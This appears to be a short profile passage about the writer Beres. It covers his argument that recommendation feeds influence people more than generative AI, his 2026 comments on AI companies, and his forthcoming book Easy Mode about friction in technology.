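In his newsletter issue about TikTok, Beres argued that recommendation systems have more influence over people than generative AI does. These systems choose which video, post or product a person sees next, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. Unlike a chatbot, which needs a prompt, a feed starts choosing as soon as someone opens the app, and most people never think of it as AI.

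The argument fits his last question to Gary Marcus, about harmful algorithms that existed before ChatGPT, and his account of what Facebook did to headlines. It is hard to test, because influence could mean hours of attention, changed opinions or changes in what other people produce. The two kinds of software have also become harder to tell apart. A feed can recommend videos that generative AI made, and a chatbot that picks three news sources out of hundreds is recommending them.

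In 2026 Beres also commented on AI companies on Bluesky. His subjects included Meta's Muse and Anthropic's safety messaging around its model Claude Fable 5. These posts are quick reactions and carry less weight than an essay for which he questioned the people involved.

His largest project is a book, *Easy Mode*, planned for publication by Scribner. It is about technology, humanity and friction, meaning the effort, delay or difficulty that technology products try to remove. Beres took leave to work on it. In November 2026 his online profile said the leave would last "until July" but gave no year, so either the profile was out of date or he meant July 2027.
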